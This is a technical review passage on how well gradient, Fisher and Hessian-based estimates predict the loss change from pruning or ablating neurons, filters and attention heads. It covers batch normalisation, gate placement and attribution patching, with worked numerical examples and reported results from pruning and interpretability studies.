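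Their pruning method applies Optimal Brain Surgeon, which needs the inverse of the Hessian, and uses the empirical Fisher matrix in the Hessian's place. They start from a small multiple of the identity matrix, add the Fisher matrix one gradient at a time, and update the inverse after each addition with an algebraic identity, so they never invert a large matrix. They removed 95% of the weights from the image network ResNet-50, retraining between pruning steps. The pruned network had 72.16% accuracy, compared with 71.65% when the smallest weights were deleted instead.

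These results support using the empirical Fisher to rank weights. Singh and Alistarh say that their approximation suits uses where the scale does not matter or can be tuned. Predicting the size of a loss change requires the correct scale without tuning. They plotted predicted against actual loss along three pruning directions in ResNet-20 and found close agreement. However, these directions also adjust the surviving weights, and the damping constant can raise or lower the predicted curve.

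Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that the covariance of the gradients is proportional to the average of the squared per-example Hessians. If every example had the same Hessian, a direction with ten times the curvature would have 100 times the gradient variance. The empirical Fisher is this covariance plus the square of the average gradient, so near a minimum it would exaggerate the differences in curvature between directions, and multiplying it by a constant could not correct this.

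Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, use the empirical Fisher directly at the gate. Their score for a feature map, the output of one filter in an image network, is half the average squared slope of the loss at its gate. Their first derivation assumes that the network's distribution is close to the data's. Their second, from the KL divergence, is meant to avoid this assumption, but its last step replaces the network's labels with the data's, which requires the same assumption.

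In their experiments, the score ranked feature maps about as well as an earlier method that averages absolute slopes, and much better than weight or activation size did. Including the gradient term made pruning worse, contrary to what Laurent and colleagues found for single weights. These experiments did not test how accurately the score predicts the size of the loss change. The score also has the problem seen in Mozer and Smolensky's two-unit network, where the unit for a single exception outranked the unit for the rule.

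There is less direct evidence for language models. *Less is MoE* (2026) ranks experts, the parallel subnetworks among which some language models divide their input, by the empirical Fisher, but warns that the bias can be too large to ignore for a frozen pretrained model on a calibration set. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces a model's grammar to sentences in its training text, also uses the observed next words and notes that the two matrices agree in expectation if the model's predictions match the data. Ordinary text should come closer to this condition than memorised images do, because a model can't memorise most of its training text, but a set of 50 prompts about one task usually won't come as close.

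### Labels, samples and noise

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, attributes the popularity of the empirical Fisher to its computational advantages. But Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the network's probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for the same compute. This estimate also needs no labelled data.

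Singh and Alistarh pruned ResNet-50 in one step without retraining, using Fisher matrices computed with the data's labels and with sampled labels. With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy was 69.21% with the data's labels and 69.29% with sampled ones. With 70% removed, it was 48.35% and 48.74%. The choice of labels made little difference for ranking weights in this network. Since the sampled version takes no more compute and gets the scale right, there is little reason to prefer the data's labels when predicting a loss change.

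Sampling labels gives a noisy estimate for a confident network, though, because almost all the curvature comes from the rare samples where the network considered the label unlikely. In the two-label example, there is a 40% chance that 50 sampled labels don't include the unlikely one, and the estimate is then 55 times too small. Getting the typical error down to 10% takes about 5,300 sampled labels.

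*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) proposes a less noisy estimate that also takes one extra backward pass. The method multiplies the log-probability of every label by the square root of its probability and by a random sign, adds up the results, and squares the gradient of the sum. On average, the random signs cancel the products of different labels, which leaves the true Fisher. In the two-label example, a single draw of the signs gives either 0.208 or 0.358, an error of 27% in either case, whereas drawing a label gives 0.0052 or 15.43.

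For a few components, one can compute the true Fisher exactly without sampling labels. At a gate, it equals the Gauss-Newton curvature, which requires one forward derivative per component for each input. Sampling is worthwhile for thousands of components, because one backward pass covers all of them.

The number of inputs needed to estimate the Fisher matrix depends on the network and the use. When choosing weights to prune, Laurent and colleagues found no difference between using 1,000 examples and the whole training set, but worse results with fewer than 1,000. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which classifies emotions from recordings of brain activity, needed about 500 samples for the empirical Fisher to come close to the true one. It adds that even the true Fisher can be a poor substitute for the Hessian when training converges badly or the model does not fit the problem.

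*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) estimated the empirical Fisher of a model for images and text from 32 examples, far too few for its roughly 600 million weights. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of this matrix left its direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.987. The 32 gradients span at most 32 directions, and in every other direction the matrix contained only the damping constant. An ablation prediction uses no damping, so the same matrix would give zero curvature to any step orthogonal to all 32 gradients.

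Averaging gradients before squaring them also changes the scale. Singh and Alistarh average over batches of 100 images on ResNet-50, which saves memory and does not harm a ranking. With sampled labels, the gradients for each input average to zero over the possible labels, so squaring the average of 100 gradients gives about a hundredth of the true Fisher, or 0.0028 instead of 0.283 in the example. Multiplying by the batch size corrects this for sampled labels. It does not work for the data's labels, because their average gradient is not zero and the multiplication makes its square a hundred times larger. Losses that average over all the words in a text have the same problem.

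### Diagonal and block approximations

The full Fisher of a large network is too big to store, so pruners keep only parts of it. Keeping only the diagonal drops the cross terms, as Optimal Brain Damage does. Suppose a neuron has two outgoing weights, both equal to 1, and the slopes in the two weights are +1 and −1 on half the examples and −1 and +1 on the rest. The gate's slope is then always zero, so its Fisher curvature is also zero, but the diagonal entries add up to 2. If the two slopes are instead always both +1 or both −1, the gate's Fisher curvature is 4 and the diagonal still gives 2.

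Singh and Alistarh pruned ResNet-20 in one step. Once more than 30% of the weights were gone, pruning with the diagonal Fisher did worse than deleting the smallest weights, even though they used 16,000 examples to estimate it. A Fisher matrix with a full block for each layer did much better with 1,000 examples. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) also finds clear non-diagonal structure in the Fisher matrices of four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights.

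K-FAC compresses each block further. The gradient of a weight is the activation entering it times the slope of the loss at its output. K-FAC averages the squared activations and the squared slopes separately, then multiplies the averages. If the activation is 1 and the slope 0 on half the examples, and the reverse on the other half, every gradient is zero, but K-FAC gives a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

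In the digit classifiers of Hong and colleagues, these structural shortcuts added far more error than dropping the residual term. After 10 passes through the training data, dropping the terms between layers accounted for 6.7% of K-FAC's total error, and replacing the full blocks with an improved version of K-FAC accounted for 29.6%. After 1,000 passes, these shares rose to 8.3% and 50.7%.

Averaging the gate's squared slopes can avoid all of these errors for a single ablation, because the average already includes every cross term within the component and requires no stored matrix.

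### Choosing components on the data that measured them

The average curvature over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the true curvature along a fixed direction, but it becomes biased if the same batch also determines the direction. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) computed the 100 directions of highest curvature of a trained image network's Gauss-Newton matrix on a batch of 512 images. Along these directions, the curvature measured on the same batch was about ten times the curvature on the whole training set, while measurements on other batches were close to the training-set value.

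They explain this as regression to the mean. The steepest directions on one batch are steep partly by chance, and that part of the steepness does not carry over to other data. Batches of 2,048 images reduced the bias but did not remove it.

This bias doesn't affect the prediction for a given ablation, because the step comes from the weights or the component's output. Sorting components by their predictions brings it back. Suppose 1,000 heads all have a true curvature of 1, and each estimate has an independent error of typical size 0.3. The highest estimate will be about 2 and the lowest about 0. Estimating the curvature of the selected heads again on fresh examples removes the bias.

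### Which matrix for which measurement

The measured quantity determines both the curvature matrix and whether a gradient term belongs in the prediction.

| Measured quantity | Gradient term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the data's labels | Gradient on those labels | Hessian, or the true Fisher if the residual term is small |
| KL divergence from the intact network | None | True Fisher |
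| Logit difference | Gradient of the difference | Hessian of the difference |

Neither Fisher matrix describes the curvature of a logit difference, because both include curvature from converting logits into probabilities. In the two-label example, the logit difference is linear in the gate, so its second derivative is zero, but the true Fisher is 0.283.

The empirical Fisher fits none of the three rows unless the labels follow the network's own distribution. It measures how much a small change to a component changes the loss on individual examples, which can be useful for ranking components. Pruning papers often present half of it as the predicted increase in loss. For the confident network in the two-label example, that prediction is 0.0026, about 260 times smaller than the measured increase of 0.675.

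## Removing whole filters and neurons

Each neuron, or filter in an image network, has one set of weights that feed into it and another that carry its output onward. A filter's incoming set alone can hold thousands of weights. Removing a neuron or filter can mean zeroing either set or both. The quadratic prediction depends on this choice even when the resulting network computes the same function.

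### One removal written in several ways

A ReLU neuron without a bias can be removed by zeroing its incoming weights, which makes its output always zero, or its outgoing weights, which disconnects its output from the rest of the network. Zeroing both has the same effect, so the measured loss change is identical in all three cases. But the expansion uses a different weight change in each case, so its predictions can differ.

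In the two-label example, put a gate a on the component's incoming weights and a gate b on its outgoing weights. The ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged, so the component adds 4ab to the logit of the correct label, and the loss is

L(a, b) = ln(1 + exp(−4ab)).

At a = b = 1 the correct label has probability p = 0.982, and the derivatives are

- L_a = L_b = −4(1 − p) = −0.072
- L_aa = L_bb = 16p(1 − p) = 0.283
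- L_ab = 16p(1 − p) − 4(1 − p) = 0.211

Moving only one gate from 1 to 0 gives the earlier prediction, −L_a + ½L_aa = 0.213, and moving both gives

−L_a − L_b + ½(L_aa + 2L_ab + L_bb) = 0.144 + 0.493 = 0.637.

The measured change is 0.675, so the two-sided prediction looks far better. This is a coincidence of using a component that adds 4 to the logit, as repeating the calculation with 2 or 8 shows.

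| Added to the logit | One-sided prediction | Two-sided prediction | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.448 | 1.078 | 0.566 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.046 | 0.693 |

Shrinking both sides together makes the output fall as α² instead of α. That doubles the slope at the intact network and raises the curvature, so the two-sided prediction is always larger here. The prediction is almost twice the true change for a component that adds 2, but still 15 times too small for one that adds 8. The product ab also adds a residual term of −0.072, which is zero with a single gate. A Gauss-Newton matrix omits this term, so it would give 0.709 instead of 0.637. Anyone who reports a prediction should therefore specify where the gate is applied.

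*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that, for a ReLU neuron, the sum of gradient times weight over the incoming weights and bias equals the sum over the outgoing weights. *FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025) defines a first-order pruning score over all of a unit's parameters and gives a channel's incoming and outgoing weights as an example. Including both sets of weights makes every score in a plain ReLU network twice the first-order prediction of the loss change, but leaves the ranking the same.

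Because of the equality, and because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, the signed first-order scores in a network without biases add up to the same total in every layer. The average score in a layer of 512 units is therefore one eighth of that in a layer of 64. A pruner who ranks all units together will tend to favour removing units from the wide layer for this reason alone.

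The three removals stop being equivalent if the neuron has a bias. With a bias of 2, zeroing only the incoming weights leaves a constant output of 2, which is a different ablation from setting the output to zero. With other nonlinear functions, the removals can reach the same end point by different paths. For example, if a neuron applies tanh to an incoming sum of 3, its output is 0.995. The slope of the output is 0.995 with respect to a gate on the output, but only 0.030 with respect to a gate on the incoming weights, because tanh is nearly flat at 3. Closing either gate brings the output to zero, yet the first-order predictions differ by a factor of 34.

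### Rescaling a neuron without changing the network

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, such as 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's outputs. A score meant to measure the effect of removing the neuron should not change either.

The derivative-based scores pass this test. When a weight grows by a factor of s, its gradient shrinks by a factor of s and its second derivative by s², so the products gₖwₖ and hₖₖwₖ² don't change. The loss as a function of the gate doesn't change either. Damping breaks this property. With λ = 0.01 and incoming weights of norm 1, damping adds ½λ‖w‖² = 0.005 to the prediction. After the rescaling by 10, it adds 0.5, which is more than twice the undamped prediction in the two-label example.

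Scores based on size fail outright. In trained image classifiers, Asiaee multiplied each unit in the layer before the output by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Every logit changed by less than 0.00001. Asiaee used each score to choose half of the units to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. The table gives the overlap between the two sets, which is the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

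| Score | Small image network | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance times squared length of the outgoing weights | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Output variance alone | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Weight size | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.356 |

Ranking by variance or weight size thus kept the same units no more often than chance would. Narrowing the factors to between 0.1 and 10 barely helped, with overlaps of 0.36 to 0.39. The score that held up is the quadratic formula for the case where the output layer is linear, the measured quantity is the squared change in the logits, and the unit's output is replaced by its mean. Asiaee did not run the loss-based Taylor scores through this test, but by the algebra above they would pass if computed exactly.

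### Normalisation can hide a removal completely

Most image networks pass each filter's output through batch normalisation. This step subtracts the mean of the output over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If z is the filter's output, with mean m and standard deviation s, the result is

γ(z − m)/√(s² + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

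If the gate comes before the normalization step, the filter's output becomes αz, its mean becomes αm and its standard deviation becomes αs, so α cancels when ε is ignored. The loss L(α) is then constant for every positive α and jumps only at α = 0. Every derivative at α = 1 is zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order around that point predicts that removing the filter won't change the loss, however large the actual change is.

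Including ε turns the jump into a very steep slope. Suppose s is 1, ε is 0.00001, and the filter's normalised output adds 4 to the correct label's logit on some example.

| Gate before normalisation | Share of the normalised output left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 30% | 0.244 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.675 |

Almost all of the removal's effect occurs in the last hundredth of the path. If the gate is placed after the normalisation instead, the output shrinks in proportion to α and the derivatives are informative again.

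Molchanov and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained the image network ResNet-18 to 94.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each of its eight blocks contains two convolutions (layers of filters) and a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Batch normalisation follows the first convolution. They computed the rank correlation between each of several scores and the squared loss change from removing each feature map, averaged over ten runs. These are the results for the first convolutions.

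| Score | Gate after normalisation | Gate before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.955 | 0.275 |
| Second order, with the gradient term | 0.968 | 0.376 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.855 | 0.350 |
| First order, squared on each image before averaging | 0.775 | 0.642 |

The gate's position made no difference for the second convolutions, because their output joins the skip connection before any further normalisation. The three main scores for these convolutions were 0.811, 0.849 and 0.707.

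Molchanov and colleagues attribute the drop to the normalisation layer, and the cancellation of α explains how it arises. The cancellation also explains the last row of the table, because only the slope of the whole batch's loss has to be zero. The slopes on single images can be large as long as they cancel, and squaring them before averaging prevents that. However, the argument predicts scores with almost no information, so it does not explain why the other three correlations stay as high as 0.3.

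With the gate in the right place, the gradient term alone ranked the filters better than the curvature term alone. Using both terms ranked them best, though the gain over the gradient term alone was small, from 0.955 to 0.968. For this comparison, Molchanov and colleagues squared Optimal Brain Damage's estimates to match the squared loss changes.

The cancellation only happens when the network computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. After training, networks normally use stored averages, so a gate before the normalisation does change the output. Setting α = 0 then leaves the constant β − γm/s instead of zero. If β is 0, γ and s are 1, and m is −2, the removed filter still sends 2 to the next layer, whereas a gate after the normalisation would send 0. The derivatives with respect to the two gates therefore predict the effects of different ablations.

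### Results on ImageNet

Molchanov and colleagues then tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested only the first-order score because the Hessian did not fit in memory. For each network they set filters to zero one at a time, measured the effect using a few thousand images, and compared it with the score from a gate after batch normalisation. The table pools filters from all the tested layers, except in the third column of numbers.

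| Network | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Linear correlation within layers, averaged | Rank correlation of weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.964 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.825 | 0.300 |

In ResNet-101 the score orders the filters nearly correctly and is roughly proportional to the measured effect of removing them. In VGG11 the order is almost perfect, but the linear relation is much weaker. Within single layers the linear relation is strong, so the factor between score and effect probably differs from layer to layer. In DenseNet-201 the linear correlation is higher than the rank correlation, which can happen when the score fits the few filters with large effects but misorders the many with small ones.

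The linear correlations in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 don't justify Molchanov and colleagues' conclusion that they can predict the loss change for every neuron almost exactly. A linear correlation ignores any constant factor, and a few large values can determine it, especially after squaring. Suppose five filters have measured loss changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1, and the predictions are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. The order of the first four is reversed, and the largest prediction is less than a third of the measured value. The linear correlation between the squared values is still above 0.999, while the rank correlation is zero. Squaring also removes the sign, so the study can't show whether the score separates helpful filters from harmful ones.

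The score is nevertheless a good way to choose what to prune. Its rank correlation stayed above 0.93 in ResNet-101, DenseNet-201 and VGG11, whereas an older first-order score, computed from layer outputs, reached 0.968 in VGG11 but only 0.472 in DenseNet-201 and 0.287 in ResNet-101. When Molchanov and colleagues added whole channels of the skip connections to the ResNet-101 comparison, the new score's rank correlation was 0.946 and its linear correlation fell to 0.806. After pruning and retraining, ResNet-101 needed 40% fewer arithmetic operations and lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, though that result depends on the retraining as well as on the score.

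### Adding up gradients over a large group

A pruner without gates can apply the first-order formula to a filter's own weights. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, then either sums the products and squares the sum, or squares each product and sums the squares. Only the first method gives the square of a predicted loss change. But Molchanov and colleagues found that it correlated very weakly with the measured effect when the group of weights was large, and they used the second for filter weights. They explain that the expected gradient tends to zero as training converges.

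The sum is the slope of the loss when all the filter's weights shrink together. At a minimum this slope is zero, so the whole effect of removing the filter comes from the curvature and higher-order terms. If training used the original weight-decay penalty, the slope settles at −λ‖w‖² instead, and the first-order score ranks filters by the size of their weights, which is the criterion it was meant to replace. For filters that feed into batch normalisation, the sum is exactly zero on every batch from the start of training. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this result by showing that the gradient of such a filter's weights and bias is always perpendicular to the weights and bias.

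Near convergence, a pruner's measurements on small batches are therefore mostly noise. Suppose a filter has 2,304 weights, and on each batch every product of gradient and weight is +0.001 or −0.001 at random. The sum of squares is 0.0023 on every batch. The square of the sum also averages 0.0023, but its standard deviation across batches is 0.0033. Averaged over 30 batches, as many as Molchanov and colleagues used on ImageNet, it still has an error of about 26%. The sum of squares is steadier, but it drops every cross term within the filter and no longer estimates a loss change.

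A gate after batch normalisation avoids most of this because it scales only two parameters, γ and β. The slope of the loss at that gate is γ times the gradient with respect to γ plus β times the gradient with respect to β. This slope also averages to zero at a minimum, so predicting the loss change still requires the curvature term.

### First-order against second-order scores

Lin and colleagues tested how much the curvature term matters for choosing which channels to remove. They trained the image network VGG16 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, to an accuracy of 92.26%, and computed first-order and second-order scores on 256 images. In the deepest convolutional layer, the choice of score made little difference to accuracy. Removing the 20% of channels with the lowest scores lowered accuracy by 0.30 percentage points with the first-order score and 0.20 with the second-order score. Removing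 10% lowered it by 0.12 and 0.09 points, although the overlap between the two sets of removed channels was only 0.79.

Pruning every layer at once gave very different results. That test used another score, based on how differently a channel responds to different classes, to pick candidates for removal, and used the Taylor score only to decide which channels to protect.

| Parameters removed, first / second order | Accuracy lost, first order | Accuracy lost, second order |
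|---|---|---|
| 8.4% / 8.6% | 64.2 points | 24.9 points |
| 12.6% / 12.6% | 68.9 points | 27.7 points |
| 23.4% / 22.6% | 75.7 points | 43.3 points |
| 30.4% / 29.8% | 80.6 points | 80.4 points |

At the lightest setting the removed sets still had an average overlap of 0.83, so a few channels must account for most of the gap. The first-order score probably failed to protect some damaging channels because their slope at the intact network was close to zero, as can happen in the two-label example. But the experiment measured accuracy after many removals, which also depends on interactions between the removed channels, so it does not show how closely either score predicts the loss change from removing a single channel. Three epochs of retraining nearly closed the gap at the third setting, with accuracies of 87.60% and 87.64%.

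A pruning method can compute a second-order score for a whole unit from gate slopes alone. *PruneShift* (2026) averages the slopes over examples to get μ and the squared slopes to get F, and predicts that removing the unit changes the loss by −μ + ½F. If the slope is −0.3 on one example and +0.1 on another, μ is −0.1, F is 0.05 and the predicted change is 0.125. The paper does not interpret F as the Hessian or the Fisher matrix. This is right because F is the empirical Fisher at the gate, which adds almost nothing to the gradient term for a confident network.

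### Crossing the kink of another neuron

Removing a unit changes the inputs of every later unit it feeds, and some of these may switch on or off. Suppose a neuron outputs 4α, where α = 1 leaves it intact and α = 0 removes it, and a later neuron computes ReLU(3 − 4α). Removing the first neuron changes the later neuron's input from −1 to 3, so its output rises from 0 to 3. If the loss increases by the same amount as that output, the removal raises the loss by 3. But the quadratic prediction is 0, because the later neuron is off at α = 1 and its slope and curvature there are both zero.

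The prediction can also be too large. If the later neuron computes ReLU(4α − 3), it outputs 1 in the intact network and 0 after the removal, so the loss falls by 1. The slope at α = 1 is 4, so the predicted fall is 4. Neither error can be detected from the Hessian at the intact network, because the bend in the ReLU lies elsewhere on the path.

Asiaee bounds the remainder within a region where no later ReLU switches, so the logits are linear in the unit's output. There, the third derivative is at most a constant for the loss, times the cube of the length of the outgoing weights, times the cube of each later layer's largest stretching factor. If every later layer can double the length of a vector, one more layer multiplies the bound by eight. Asiaee infers that the quadratic should be more accurate for units near the output, but this inference rests on the bound, and typical errors may grow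 much more slowly with the number of later layers. The bound also doesn't apply to a removal that crosses into another region, as removing a whole neuron easily can.

Some language models contain even sharper switches. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) tests whether the expansion predicts the KL divergence from rounding a model's weights to fewer bits. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their experts, small changes to the weights can flip the choice of expert. The response to rounding is then not smooth even for small changes, so making the change smaller does not guarantee that the expansion will work.

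### How large a step the quadratic covers

Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, measured the range of weight changes over which the quadratic approximation is accurate in a transformer with 107 million parameters. They added random noise of typical size σ to every weight and compared the true loss change with the change predicted by the gradient and curvature terms. The relative error stayed low and nearly constant up to σ of about 0.001, then rose sharply.

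This is a poor threshold for removals, because the two kinds of step are hardly comparable. Adding noise of 0.001 to each of 107 million weights gives a step of length 10. Removing a neuron with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.03 gives a step of length 0.95, about eleven times shorter. But the noise moves the network only about 0.001 along the direction of that neuron's weights, and the removal moves it roughly 950 times as far. Random noise spreads over so many directions that positive and negative third-order contributions largely cancel, which can't happen when a removal puts the entire step into one direction.

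Rescaling the weights can also make the same removal ten times as long in weight space without changing what the network computes, so no fixed length can separate safe removals from unsafe ones. The threshold of 0.001 comes from a single model at one point in its training, with the loss computed on eight sequences of text.

A better measure is how far towards full removal the expansion stays accurate, which a plot of the loss against the gate shows. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) applies this idea to rounding the weights of a language model. It moves the weights a fraction of the way towards their rounded values and compares the estimated loss change with the true one at each point. The second-order estimate improved as the fraction shrank, and the gradient term alone was quite accurate at one hundredth of the way or less.

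The paper attributes the failure at the full step to the radius of convergence, the distance within which a complete Taylor series adds up to the true function. But a removal can lie well inside this radius and still be far too large for a second-order prediction. In the two-label example, the radius around α = 1 is 1.27 and the removal is a step of length 1, so the complete series converges to the measured 0.675, but its first two terms reach only 0.213.

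## Attention heads and neurons in language models

In the two-label example, only one nonlinear function lies between the component and the loss. In a language model, the output of an attention head passes through every later layer before it reaches the loss. Nanda's essay *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique of that name, lists five sources of nonlinearity along the way: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of those weights by the vectors that the head averages, the neurons, the normalisation steps, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

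### From one head's output to the loss

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take that sum as input. Removing a head removes its output from the stream, which changes the logits directly and also indirectly, because later heads and neurons receive different inputs.

A later head compares a query vector, made from the current word, with a key vector for each word so far, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the ablation lowers a score from 6 to −2, relative to the other scores, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.020, and adding the curvature raises the prediction to 0.098.

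Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has two entries, 4 from the rest of the network and 3 from the head. Its length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the head's entry is 0.6, and removing the head reduces that entry by 0.6, to 0. The slope alone gives an estimated drop of 0.384, and adding the curvature term gives 0.591. If the rest of the network contributes 40 instead of 4, the estimate from the slope alone is within 0.6% of the true drop. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends more on the size of the removed part relative to the whole stream than on its absolute size. This fits Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, in which linear estimates worked well for the outputs of single heads and badly for the whole residual stream.

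Direct and indirect effects can also cancel. Suppose a head raises the correct logit by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later layer, so the true effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.005, which is 20 times too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify flat attention weights and this cancellation as the two main reasons why gradient-based estimates miss important components. To handle flat attention weights, they recompute the weights exactly for queries and keys and linearise only the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two ordinary runs. To handle cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. In a 12-billion-parameter model, both changes reduced the number of important components missed.

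### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching avoids all of these errors because it replaces the component's output and runs the rest of the network. It is therefore the standard for judging any estimate of the same replacement. But it needs a separate run for each component, or for each combination of component and position if the researcher wants to know where in the text a component acts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens.

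Attribution patching estimates the same effect as the gradient of the output measure times δ, the new activation minus the old one. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to rank components and then patch the top ones exactly. This corrects the estimates for components wrongly ranked near the top, but they never patch a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero, so that error remains.

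Michel and colleagues' head score is the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of replacing a head's output with zero, except that it takes absolute values. Kwon and colleagues (2022) later pruned transformers using the squared derivative of the loss with respect to each gate, which is the empirical Fisher information for that gate.

### One step in the weights, many in the activations

Sok and colleagues remove a head by setting its slice of the layer's output matrix to zero. This step is the same for every input in weight space, but in activation space it is minus the head's output, which varies with the input. Expanding the loss to second order in either space gives the same prediction because the head's output is linear in the output matrix.

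Suppose a head has one output weight, equal to 1, and outputs 2 on one input and −1 on another. On the first input, the loss has slope −0.2 and curvature 0.1 with respect to the head's output. On the second, the slope is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.3.

| Input | Step | Gradient term | Curvature term | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | +1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
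| Average | | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.425 |

In weight space, the slope is −0.25 and the curvature is 0.35, so a step of −1 also gives 0.25 + 0.175 = 0.425. Each input's derivatives must be multiplied by that input's own step before averaging. Using the average output (0.5), average slope (−0.05) and average curvature (0.2) instead gives 0.05, less than an eighth of the correct value.

Ablating a head can be described as a change to its output matrix or to its output, but the two descriptions are not equivalent for every intervention. Zeroing the weights changes the head's output at every position in the text, so the weight-space curvature includes cross terms between positions. Suppose the head acts at two positions, each with a step of 1 and a curvature of 0.1, and the cross term between them is 0.2. The curvature term for the whole head is 0.3, but the terms for separate patches at each position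 add up to 0.1. Replacing the head's output with its value on another input can't be described as a change to the output matrix, because no single change of weights produces a different replacement on each input.

*Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a further-trained version. It gives one first-order estimate of the effect of replacing a component's activation and another for replacing its weights, and uses both to screen all heads and neurons before exact tests. The weight step is the change that the further training made, so the two estimates can disagree. A component's activation can differ between the models because earlier layers changed, even if the component's own weights did not.

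### The Hessian-vector product

A second-order estimate adds ½δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate from attribution patching, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the loss. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, H has 16.8 million, but the estimate doesn't require computing each one. Zhang and Wang compute the gradient g, then differentiate g·δ with respect to the activation while holding δ fixed. This gives Hδ, whose dot product with δ is the curvature along the step.

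For example, let the output measure be M = x²y, with x = 1, y = 2 and a step δ = (0.5, 1). The gradient is g = (2xy, x²), so the first-order estimate is g·δ = xy + x² = 3. Differentiating xy + x² with δ held fixed gives Hδ = (y + 2x, x) = (4, 1). The curvature term is half the dot product of Hδ with δ, or 1.5, so the quadratic estimate is 4.5. The true change is 4.75.

On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt and the version with the curvature term took 2.2 seconds. According to an appendix to the study, this overhead is low because one Hessian-vector product covers all components at once, and each component's correction is its part of the result. But that part also contains the cross terms with every other component. Suppose two heads each have a curvature of 0.2 and a step of 1, and the cross term between them is 1. The correction for patching one head alone is 0.1,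 but the shared product gives 0.6. The formula in the main text is for patching a single component, so it needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each one.

Cross terms are usually large. In a follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the combined size of its cross terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. With all heads included, the cross terms were 77 times larger for the median head. A separate Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. A product would still take longer without that difference, because it needs a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch needs one forward pass.

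### Errors on the five strongest heads

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the task from Li and Janson's experiment, the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, and the other input swaps the names. In Greater-Than, the model completes the end year of a war, which should be later than the start year, for example 1732. In the third task, the model completes a factual statement. For the last two tasks, the other input replaces the third token with a random one. The output measure is the log-probability of the correct next token.

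The table gives each method's average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. "Five steps" splits the patch into five parts and applies the quadratic estimate to each. Integrated gradients here averages the gradient over ten points on the path between the two activations.

| Model and task | First order | Quadratic | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
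|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
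| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41 | 0.62 | not run | not run |
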